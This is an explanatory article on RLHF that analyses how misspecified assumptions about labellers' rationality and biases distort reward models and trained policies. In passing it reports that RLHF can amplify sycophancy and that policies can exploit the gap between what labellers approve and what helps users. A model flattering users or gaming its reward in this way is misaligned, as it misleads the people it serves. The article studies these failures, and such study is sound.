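# Whether wrong assumptions about human rationality matter for the reward models of large language models

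## What does a reward model assume about the people who label its data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of what the models write. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. The pretrained model is fluent but often unhelpful or untruthful, and nobody has a formula for the qualities it lacks, such as clarity or tact. But people can recognise those qualities, and they find it far easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. So developers pay labellers to judge model responses, fit a second network (the reward model) to the judgments, and train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

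Labellers make mistakes, and any method that learns from their choices must assume something about how they make them. The standard assumption is that a labeller usually picks the better response and otherwise errs at random. But psychologists have documented many systematic human errors, and researchers disagree about whether this mismatch matters in practice for language models.

### From a choice to a score

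To make a preference comparison, a labeller reads two responses to a prompt and picks one. The comparison records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not why the labeller chose as they did or how much better the chosen response was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers. Asked who the South African president is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change and that it is wise to check a recent source. A labeller may pick the Ramaphosa answer because it is right (Zuma left office in 2018), because it sounds careful, or because it is longer.

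*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this at scale for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six preference comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. To build the reward model, the team removed the last layer from a version of the language model GPT-3 and trained the rest to output a single number for each response.

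The link between the choices and the numbers is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the labeller picks the better one. Suppose r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1. With β = 1, the labeller picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The probability rises to about 95% with β = 3 and falls to 50% with β = 0.

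Training applies the formula in reverse, starting from the labellers' choices and finding the scores that make those choices most probable. If 73 of every 100 labellers choose response A over response B, A's score ends up one point higher than B's (taking β as 1). The gap depends on how often labellers choose each response, so anything that leads them to choose a response more often raises its score, whether or not it makes the response better.

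Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change the predictions. The comparisons alone also cannot separate β from the scale of the scores, because doubling β and halving every score gives the same predictions. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that estimating β requires some outside reference for the true scores. Developers commonly leave β at 1, so any difference in β changes the scale of the learned scores instead.

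The rate at which labellers agree cannot be used to separate random mistakes from shared biases, because labellers who share a bias also agree with each other. At OpenAI, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses were equally hard and labellers erred independently, that rate would imply that each labeller picked the better response about 84% of the time, but labellers who share a bias do not err independently.

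### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a close relative of the formula in 1927. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave it its present form for paired comparisons in 1952, and Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. In the account of choice that Kaufmann and colleagues give for this family of models, every option has a hidden value, the person perceives that value with random error, and the person takes whichever option looks best at that moment. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model follows if the error in the difference between two options' values has a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails).

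The same idea, called Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality, became the default in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer what a person wants from what they do. It is a reasonable default when all we know about a person is that their choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available, because this distribution then adds the fewest further assumptions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They compared it to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Practitioners mostly defend the formula on the grounds that it works. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, calls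 it a useful approximation that often works well.

### From a score to a policy

Once the reward model exists, the developer uses it to change the policy, the language model that talks to users. The standard aim is to maximise

average reward − (1/η) × KL(policy, base policy)

The base policy is the model as it stood before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two policies give every response the same probability and grows as they part. The penalty is there because the reward model is only trustworthy for responses fairly like those that labellers saw. The optimisation strength η sets how cheap it is to move away. This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as their starting point:

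policy(y) ∝ base policy(y) × exp(η r(y))

Each response y keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score; practical training algorithms approximate this. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the strength, and other papers write β for its inverse. Neither has anything to do with the labeller's β.)

Suppose A and B again have scores of 2 and 1, and the base policy writes each of them half the time. At η = 1 the trained policy writes A 73% of the time, which is the share of labellers who chose it. At η = 3 it writes A 95% of the time, and at η = 5 more than 99%, so a moderate majority among labellers becomes near-unanimity in the output. The result also depends on the base policy. If it wrote A only 10% of the time, η = 3 would bring A to 69%.

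Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the base policy drafts N responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. Increasing N has a similar effect to increasing η.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the solution above so that the policy's own probabilities stand in for the scores, then fits the policy directly to the preference comparisons. This saves a good deal of computing but makes the same assumption about labellers, because the Bradley-Terry formula still connects the scores to the choices.

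### Three ways to be wrong about a labeller

Rationality misspecification is a mismatch between how labellers choose and how the training method assumes they choose. It comes in three kinds, with very different consequences.

The assumed amount of random error may be wrong. When two responses differ by one point of reward, the formula with β = 1 predicts that a labeller will pick the better one 73% of the time. A tired labeller might pick it only 60% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.4. He may also be much more accurate on cooking questions than on tax law, in which case no single value of β describes him. Even so, over many such pairs he would pick the better response more often than the worse one.

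The Bradley-Terry model may also be wrong about how the rate of random error changes with the gap between two responses. It assumes that mistakes nearly disappear when one response is far better, so that at a gap of five points the labeller errs less than 1% of the time. A labeller who stops reading on one pair in ten and clicks at random would err nearly 6% of the time at that gap, and her error rate would level off at about 5% as the gap widened. Christiano and colleagues built this 10% of random answers into their model, on the grounds that people's error rate does not fall to zero on easy cases. Her lapses favour no particular kind of response, and she again picks the better one most of the time.

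Labellers can also make systematic errors. A labeller who reads every word and never misclicks might still overrate the longer response in each pair by 1.5 points. If a short response is worth 2 and a long one is worth 1, she compares 2 with 2.5 and picks the worse response 62% of the time. No positive value of β can describe this, because the formula always gives the better response more than an even chance. A reward model fitted to thousands of such choices will score the long response half a point higher than the short one, when it should score it a full point lower. The comparisons alone can't reveal the error, because her choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, with "quality plus a bonus for length" in place of quality, so a reward model's good fit to its data is not evidence that the labels are sound.

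A labeller's bias can be an error of reasoning rather than a matter of taste. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1983. People read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who marched against nuclear power. Most then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Most labellers comparing a right and a wrong chatbot answer to that question would probably choose the wrong one. Horter and colleagues point out that a method with one fixed rationality parameter, β, treats these shared errors as uniform noise.

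There is a parallel in inverse reinforcement learning. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a short-sighted person who walks to a nearby reward because he looks only a few steps ahead and misses another one farther away. An observer who assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward is at least about as good as the other. Across the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed the inference of rewards far more than the irrationality itself did. The simulations were toy worlds of grids and cars, so the size of the effect does not carry over to people judging text, though the reasoning does.

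Two further departures do not fit this scheme well. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists preference cycles, in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A because a different quality decides each comparison. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. The paper also lists labellers who want different things. Their disagreement violates the assumption of one shared reward, but it would be misleading to count it as error, because none of them has made a mistake.

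### What it would mean for this to matter

People who argue about whether the assumption matters often have different outcomes in mind. In the narrowest sense, it matters if the reward model ranks a worse response above a better one. The labeller who favours longer responses causes this error. The tired labeller shrinks the gap between A and B from 1 point to 0.4, but A still ranks first, so best-of-N selection picks the same response as before.

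A wrong assumption can also matter by changing what the trained policy does, which depends on the size of the gap as well as its direction. With the gap at 0.4, a policy trained at η = 3 produces A 77% of the time instead of 95%. A developer who noticed could restore the 95% by raising η to 7.5. Conversely, a reversed ranking may have no effect on behaviour if the base policy almost never produces either response.

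Most people care about whether wrong assumptions leave users worse served. A policy whose answers become ten words longer has changed its behaviour but hurt hardly anyone. Sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's view even when it is wrong, can hurt users if the view concerns a drug dose. Harm to users is also the hardest effect to measure, because the labellers' approval cannot be used to measure it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that a reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is good for them, and that a policy can exploit the difference.

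### The dispute

There are three arguments that the false assumption is harmless. The first is that individual errors should cancel out given enough labels from enough people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues the opposite but calls this the natural objection to its thesis, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which throwing out low-confidence labels generally did not help the reward model. The second is that written critiques can reveal which quality decided a choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies the lack of this information as a problem with bare choices. The third is that a reward model starts as a pretrained network that has already learned a great deal about what good answers look like, so labels may only need to point it in the right direction. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted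 the choices of labellers outside the training group almost as well as those of labellers inside it (69.6% against 72.4%), which fits this view but fits a bias shared by both groups equally well. Others argue that biases pass from labels into reward models and then into the systems people use. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, says that they "sail straight from the data into the model", and Shapira and colleagues derive conditions under which labellers' preference for agreement leads the reward model to reward agreement and the policy to become more agreeable. General theory is compatible with both views. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small bias of the worst possible kind can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong, but also that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward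 grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

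## Does it matter if the assumed amount or shape of random error is wrong?

If labellers' errors really are random, a wrong assumption about their amount or shape mostly doesn't matter. A developer who misjudges how often labellers make mistakes will usually still get a reward model that ranks responses in the right order. But the gaps between the scores will be the wrong size, which changes how a trained policy behaves. The order can also be wrong, most plausibly when labellers judge some qualities of a response much more reliably than others.

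### The wrong amount of error

Suppose that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model with some true β, and that the developer fits the reward model with β = 1. The learned scores, r̂, have to reproduce the labellers' choice probabilities, so for every pair

r̂(A) − r̂(B) = β(r(A) − r(B))

The learned reward is the true reward multiplied by β, plus a constant that makes no difference. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change their order, so best-of-N selection picks the same response as it would with the right β.

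A policy trained at a fixed η does change, because it now follows

policy(y) ∝ base policy(y) × exp(ηβ r(y))

Getting β wrong is therefore the same as getting η wrong by the same factor, which is why raising η from 3 to 7.5 made up for the tired labeller's β of 0.4. A developer who tries several values of η and keeps the one that works best will correct for β without estimating it.

A β that varies from prompt to prompt is harder to correct for. If labellers have a β of 2 on cooking questions and 0.4 on tax law, the reward model can still rank the answers to each question correctly. But training pushes the policy five times as hard on cooking as on tax law, so no single η suits both.

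This argument works only if the reward model can freely scale its scores up or down. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied a setting without that freedom in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023). They simulated people moving through small grids of coloured cells, and the learning method had to pick the person's reward from 1,000 candidates after only five pieces of feedback. When the simulated people were much noisier than the default β of 1 implies, the method did far worse with the default than with a β fitted to the person beforehand. Underestimating β did much less harm than overestimating it.

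For example, suppose a labeller picks the better response in nine pairs whose true rewards differ by 1 point, and the worse response in one pair whose true rewards differ by 3. The developer is choosing between the true reward and a rival in which all responses are equally good. If the developer assumes β is 1, the labeller's choices are about three times as probable under the true reward as under the rival. If the developer assumes β is 3, they are about 12 times as probable under the rival. This is because a mistake on a 3-point gap is then almost impossible under the true reward, so the one mistake outweighs the nine correct choices. A reward model that could set its own scores would instead have shrunk all the gaps to a third.

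Reward models for text are much closer to the free case than to a list of 1,000 candidates. They are not entirely free, because developers often stop training early or penalise large weights, and both keep the scores smaller. An overestimated β could therefore cause some of the harm it caused in the grids, but we can't tell how much from the grid results. In Ghosal and colleagues' study of seven real people, fitting β helped with demonstrations, where the controls were hard to handle, but not with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Labellers comparing long answers have a harder job, as OpenAI's 72.6% agreement rate suggests.

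The same study tested whether a fitted β can make up for biases, by simulating people with systematic errors and treating those errors as random. Fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted and with people who cared only about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. Even where fitting helped, the results were often much worse than those of an observer who knew the exact bias. We should expect this because lowering β gives a person's choices less weight, but still counts each choice as evidence that the person prefers what they chose.

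### The wrong curve

Labellers may not follow the Bradley-Terry model at any β. Let F(d) be the probability that a labeller chooses a response that is d points better than its rival. Assume only that F rises with d and that F(−d) = 1 − F(d), which means that the order of the two responses doesn't affect the choice. The logistic curve meets these conditions, and so does the curve of a labeller who clicks at random on one pair in ten. The combined curve of careful and tired labellers who share the same aims also meets them, because averaging preserves both conditions.

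Now suppose that the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, for instance by sampling twice from one language model, and collects as many labels as it takes. Write μ(y) for the probability of drawing response y. The average win rate of a response x is then

W(x) = Σ μ(y) F(r(x) − r(y))

where the sum runs over all responses y. To fit the scores, the developer maximises the probability of the observed choices. Setting the derivative for each score to zero gives

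Σ μ(y) logistic(r̂(x) − r̂(y)) = W(x)

so each response's predicted win rate has to equal its actual one. The left side rises with r̂(x), and everything else in it is the same for every response. A response with a higher win rate must therefore have a higher fitted score. The win rate W(x), in turn, rises with the true reward r(x), because F does. So the fitted scores put the responses in their true order, although the developer fitted the wrong curve.

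Ranking candidates by average win rate is an old voting rule called the Borda count. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with observing in 2023 that reward models implement it.

The fitted gaps are less trustworthy than the order. Suppose A, B and C are worth 5, 1 and 0, and the developer draws them equally often. The labeller clicks at random on one pair in ten and otherwise follows the formula with β = 1. The fitted scores are then about 3.2, 0.8 and 0. The gap between A and B shrinks by 40% but the gap between B and C by only 20%, so no single change to η would restore both.

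Real reward models never have enough labels to measure each response's win rate. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out that a response typically appears in only one comparison, whereas the chatbots on a public leaderboard they discuss had played an average of more than 26,000 matches each. A reward model must therefore estimate a response's score from labels on similar responses. The derivation describes what a flexible reward model tends towards as labels accumulate, and a real one may fall well short.

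### Where the order breaks

The derivation holds only if the labeller's error rate depends on how much better one response is than another, and not on what makes it better. This condition is hard to meet because some qualities are much easier to see than others.

Suppose correctness is worth 2 points and politeness is worth 1. A labeller cannot easily check facts, so when two responses differ only in correctness, she picks the correct one 69% of the time (a β of 0.4). She notices rudeness at once, so when they differ only in politeness, she picks the polite one 95% of the time (a β of 3). She picks a correct but rude response over a polite but wrong one 55% of the time. So she is always more likely than not to pick the better response.

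But if the four kinds of response turn up equally often, the polite, wrong response wins 57% of its comparisons with the other kinds, and the rude, correct one wins only 43%, so the reward model will score the polite one higher. More labels from her would not help, because these are the win rates the model would converge to. Her choices would not look biased to anyone inspecting them pair by pair, but the reward model overvalues politeness just as it would if she were biased. This seems the most worrying way for the assumption about random error to fail in language models, because a response's tone is usually easy to judge even when its facts are hard to check, as they often are.

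The order can also come out wrong if the dataset compares some responses with weaker alternatives than others. The Bradley-Terry formula corrects for this when labellers really follow the model, but the correction is wrong if the assumed curve is wrong. For example, the earlier labeller clicks at random on one pair in ten. Response A is worth 6, and the developer compares it only with D, which is worth 0. The labeller picks A 95% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 2.9 points. Response B is worth 5, and the developer compares it only with C, which is worth 2.5, and compares C with D. The labeller picks the better response 88% of the time in each of these pairs, which gives a fitted gap of 2 points for each. B therefore ends up 4 points above D and outranks A, although A is better.

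Differences in what labellers want create another difficulty, unrelated to error. Gölz and colleagues give each user a separate Bradley-Terry model, with values between 0 and 1, and ask how far the average value of the trained policy can fall below the best achievable average. Suppose each user would choose a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time, which implies a β of about 4.6. Let 10.5% of users value response A at 1 and every alternative at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every alternative at 0.05. A then wins half of its comparisons, so it looks no better than the alternatives, even though its average value is 0.105 and each alternative's is 0.045. The logistic curve flattens out at large gaps, so the win rates understate how strongly the minority prefers A.

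With that β, no method that sees one comparison per user can guarantee more than 1/2.3 of the best average value when there are many possible responses. If the developer draws pairs independently and does not limit how far the policy moves from the base policy, RLHF falls short by a factor of at most about 5.5. If the policy has to stay close to the base policy, the worst case grows exponentially with β, and if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, it has no limit. The paper constructs these worst cases by hand. The exponential one needs a base policy that almost never writes the response that dominates the comparison data. What happens when the comparisons come from the base policy itself is an open question.

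Disagreement can also produce preference cycles. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic case. A third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. All three responses have the same win rate, so the reward model gives them the same score. Even without a cycle, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others can fail to get the highest score. If A beats both B and C by 55% to 45%, but B beats C by 90% to 10%, then B has a higher win rate than A and gets a higher score.

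Xiao and colleagues argue that this rarely happens in practice because labels are expensive. If exactly one labeller judges each pair of responses to a prompt, every observed win rate is 0% or 100%, and they prove that the reward model gives the highest score to a response that beats all the others. To extend this result to data with several labels per pair, they propose taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. With enough labels per pair, this would help with the polite, wrong response above, because the rude, correct one, with its 55% win rate, would win the majority vote and be ranked correctly. But developers rarely pay for that many labels, and when a pair has only one, the "majority" is a single person's click, which is subject to random error. A reward model that matches the order of those clicks may still rank the responses incorrectly by quality.

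### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues claim that a reward model only has to identify the better response, so any transformation that preserves the order of the true scores should work equally well. They conclude that the Bradley-Terry model is optional. They propose the simpler method of training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without using the other response, and taking the classifier's output as the score.

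They tested this in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets of prompts, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Existing reward models simulated the labellers, with β set between 0.5 and 10, which made 5% to 38% of the labels wrong. The team then drew 500 responses per prompt, kept the one that the new reward model scored highest, and checked how the simulated labeller rated it. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry reward models, which did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

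These simulated labellers followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, yet a method that didn't use the formula beat one that assumed it. Knowing the true curve apparently mattered less than how well each method handled limited, noisy data. This is good evidence that the exact shape of random error is a minor concern for best-of-N selection. It isn't evidence about systematic error, because the simulated labellers were always at least as likely to choose the better response as the worse one. It also doesn't show that putting responses in the right order is enough for training a policy, because best-of-N depends only on order. Sun and colleagues claim that order is enough for methods that sample and select, and for contextual bandits (problems in which a system picks one option at a time in light of the situation).

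Their theoretical guarantee is also hard to apply to human labels. If a reward model agrees with the labels more than 85% of the time, it is guaranteed to mostly agree with the true order. OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT fell short of that threshold, predicting labellers' choices about 70% of the time.

When a developer trains the policy instead, the size of the gaps matters. In the earlier example, responses A and B are 4 points apart, but the fitted reward puts them only 2.4 points apart. Suppose the base policy writes A 1% of the time and B 99% of the time. At η = 1.5, training on the true scores would raise A to 80%. Training on the fitted scores raises it to only 27%, so most users still get the worse response even though the reward model ranks the two correctly. Gölz and colleagues run into the same problem in their theory. To put a limit on how badly RLHF can do when the policy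 must stay near the base policy, they would need to know the magnitudes of the rewards as well as their order. Xiao and colleagues go further and argue that for language models the distribution over responses matters more than the ranking or the winner. They say that if 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, a policy that always gives the first answer ignores the minority.

Getting the gaps between rewards wrong does limited harm if the reward model still has the order right. Training then raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one in every pair, so on any given prompt, the policy's average true reward cannot fall below the base policy's, whatever the value of η. The developer loses some of the available improvement, or changes the policy more than intended, but does not train it towards worse answers, whereas a reversed order can do so.

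The sizes of the gaps are also the part of the reward that depends most on the assumed curve. A labeller who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the responses, because she would choose a slightly better response as reliably as a much better one. Developers can estimate how much better a response is only because labellers sometimes choose the worse response, and do so less often when the gap is large. To turn an error rate into a gap, a developer has to assume a curve. *Human irrationality* supports the point about mistakes with a proof that a noisily rational person's behaviour can carry arbitrarily more information about what she wants than a perfectly rational person's.

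### Studies of people who are not noisily rational

Well before anyone trained chatbots with reward models, researchers in inverse reinforcement learning were asking how much a wrong model of the person matters. In most of their experiments, people or simulated people acted in small artificial worlds rather than comparing texts.

*Human irrationality* simulates a range of biases by altering the equation a rational planner uses to value its options. An optimist, for example, inflates the probability of good outcomes. The main experiment used random worlds with ten states and two actions, and the observer had to work out which of 64 possible rewards the person had. When the observer knew the bias, every type except one based on loss aversion had some strength at which the person's behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did.

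When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality, the result could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. An observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The serious losses come from treating a systematic error as random. This pattern agrees with the algebra above, in which a wrong amount of random error does little harm.

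Hong and Bhatia reach a more hopeful conclusion, and their two theorems show what it depends on. They measure how wrong the model of the person is by the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts. Their negative theorem shows that a tiny bias can ruin the inferred reward in tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. To prove it, they construct a bias that affects only the actions that happen to be in the data, which no real bias would do.

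Their positive theorem rules out such constructions by requiring the probability of each action to vary smoothly with the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead her to choose vanilla. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most a constant times the average divergence. Hong and Bhatia give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, but it appeared to hold for the biases they simulated, including short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players failed to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. As the team moved the assumed model from a near-perfect player towards the real ones, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

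The theorem does not transfer directly to reward models for text. It assumes that only one setting of the reward's parameters fits the data best, but a large neural network can represent the same scores with many sets of weights. It also limits the error in the parameters, not the loss from acting on them, and Hong and Bhatia note that there are always environments in which a small disagreement about the reward has large consequences. The theorem still suggests that ordinary, smooth departures from the assumed model should not produce wildly wrong rewards.

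But even a small error in the reward can reverse the ranking of two responses. The tired labeller picks the better response 60% of the time when the formula predicts 73%, a divergence of about 0.04. Another labeller compares two responses of nearly equal quality, and the formula predicts that he will pick the better one 55% of the time. Because that response is shorter and he slightly prefers long answers, he picks it only 45% of the time, a divergence of about 0.02. By this measure, the formula fits his choices better than hers. Yet a reward model fitted to her choices ranks her two responses correctly, while one fitted to his ranks the worse response higher.

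## Can more data and larger reward models cancel systematic error?

More data cannot cancel a bias that most labellers share, because the reward model just learns to copy their choices more closely, including the mistaken ones. More data does average out random error, and it can cancel biases that point in opposite directions. Larger reward models also rely less on crude cues such as length.

### The argument from scale

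A developer with millions of labels need not worry much about random error, because thousands of sound labels on similar pairs outweigh a careless one. A larger network can also draw finer distinctions, such as between a long answer that is thorough and a long answer that repeats itself. If the labellers vary, those who overrate long answers may offset those who overrate short ones.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *WorldPM* that reward models benefit from more data and larger size. They trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with readers' votes as the labels. Reward models give high scores to some answers that look good but are wrong, and the team suggests that too little training data may cause this. In most of their pairs, the answer with more votes is also the longer one, so a reward model learns early to favour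 length. After that, it can improve only by correctly predicting the votes on the remaining pairs, where voters preferred the shorter answer, so it has to learn qualities that account for both kinds of pair. The team also wants preference modelling to depend less on "the subjective cognition of a small number of humans", which is close to the claim that varied labellers' biases offset each other.

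### More data, more certainty

Suppose a short, correct answer is worth 1.0 and a padded version is worth 0.6. Labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, except that they add 1.0 to the padded answer for its length. The padded answer therefore appears to lead by 0.6 and wins 65% of comparisons.

A reward model estimates this lead from the share of comparisons that the padded answer wins. The standard error of the estimate, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is about

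1/√(n p(1 − p))

where n is the number of comparisons and p is the padded answer's win rate. The standard error is 0.21 with 100 comparisons and 0.02 with 10,000. So 95% of the time, the estimated lead falls between about 0.2 and 1.0 with 100 comparisons, and between 0.56 and 0.64 with 10,000. The true lead is −0.4. With only ten comparisons, the short answer would still win a majority about 10% of the time, by luck. With 100, it would do so about once in a thousand times. More data makes the wrong answer more certain.

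The average squared error of the estimate is its variance (the standard error squared) plus the square of its bias. The bias here is 1.0, and more comparisons don't change it. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 cuts the variance from 0.044 to 0.0004, which reduces the average squared error by only 4%.

Now suppose that the labellers don't prefer longer answers but are careless, with a β of 0.5. The padded answer has a 45% chance of winning each comparison. It has about a 14% chance of winning a majority of 100 comparisons, but almost no chance of winning a majority of 10,000. As in the previous section, a low β shrinks the fitted gap (here from 0.4 to 0.2) but leaves the answers in the right order.

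Statisticians call an estimate consistent if it approaches the correct value as data accumulate. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, note that a policy trained on human feedback is consistent only if the developer has correctly specified both the reward and how people choose. Their method reduces the variance of the estimate when the specification is wrong. In the length example, lower variance would help the estimated lead settle on 0.6 with less data.

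Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, make a similar distinction between errors that more data reduces and effects that persist however much preference data a developer collects. When they fine-tuned language models on survey answers and on people's solutions to programming problems, more data brought the variety of the outputs close to that of the human data. Labellers' taste for conventional wording is one of the persistent effects, because even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result about labellers' preference for agreement.

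### When biases cancel

Suppose half the labellers add 1.0 for length and the other half subtract 1.0. The first half pick the padded answer 65% of the time and the second half pick it 20%. Overall, the padded answer wins 42% of comparisons, so the short answer correctly comes out ahead.

This works for biases of any strength. Let d be the true gap between the better and the worse response, and let F be the labellers' choice curve, as in the previous section. If half the labellers favour the better response by an extra b points and half favour the worse one by b points, the better response wins a majority when

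F(d + b) + F(d − b) > 1

Since F(d − b) = 1 − F(b − d), this is the same as F(d + b) > F(b − d), which is true whenever d > 0. Opposite biases of equal strength therefore never reverse the majority on a pair, but they shrink the fitted gap (from 0.4 to 0.32 in the example).

The balance doesn't have to be exact. In the example, the padded answer ranks higher only when more than about 67% of labellers favour length. But the margin is smaller when the answers are closer in quality, so bias does the most damage to close comparisons. If the short answer were better by only 0.1, a 54% share would be enough to reverse the order.

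Recruiting varied labellers helps only if their biases vary too. A long, confident answer may impress people of all ages and from many countries, and then their biases do not cancel out. A preference for length is probably one such shared bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are systematically over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, although some of them will have been longer because they were better.

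A bias can also cancel when it is unrelated to the content of the response, such as some labellers' tendency to choose whichever answer appears first. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that when the error rate depends on whether the first or second response is better, the errors are equivalent to errors at a single, uniform rate, provided the method's output changes sign when the two responses swap places. A difference between two reward scores meets this condition. If a labeller errs on 10% of pairs when the better response comes first and on 30% when it comes second, shuffling the order makes the errors equivalent to a uniform 20% error rate. Shuffling doesn't cancel a bias towards longer answers, because an answer's length doesn't depend on its position.

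In an intermediate case, labellers make more mistakes on pairs with a certain feature. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated this by concentrating reversed labels along a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features followed a Gaussian distribution (a symmetrical bell curve), the fitted reward still pointed in the right direction. With skewed features, it had errors in direction as well as size. Wang and colleagues found that the lengths of Stack Exchange answers are skewed, with a long tail, so the Gaussian result may not apply to length.

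### Experiments with wrong labels

Reward models tolerate a surprising number of random labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this on RewardBench, a public benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Accuracy was 84% with clean labels, 80% when a quarter of the labels were random, 76% when half were, and 53%, close to chance, when all were. The paper also tested what it calls systematic shift, which hardly affected accuracy. This shift was an error in how labellers used the rating scale, not a bias towards any kind of response.

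Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much random error slows learning. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of labellers and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. The small models picked the best of up to 8,192 responses, and the large model scored the winners. The best achievable improvement grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root by only about 40%. When they added random error that changed a third of the labels, the same formula still explained about 95% of the variation, compared with 99% before. Their theory predicts this, because the noise changes a constant in the formula but not its shape.

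This is good evidence that data can overcome random error, but the experiment couldn't measure systematic error, because the large model's scores defined what counted as a good response. If that model overrated long answers, small models that favored long answers would have been counted as successful.

Errors that lean one way are worse than random ones because they can reverse the order of two answers. In the earlier example of a short answer and its padded version, careful labellers with a β of 1 and no bias would pick the short one 60% of the time. If the developer replaces a quarter of their labels with coin flips, the short answer still wins 57% of comparisons. If that quarter all favour the padded answer instead, the short one wins only 45%.

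*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports an experiment closer to this second case, which tested whether reward models trained on data contaminated with sycophantic preferences could still recognise correct answers. The standard Bradley-Terry reward model generally did worse than two alternatives designed to resist such signals, particularly when contamination was high.

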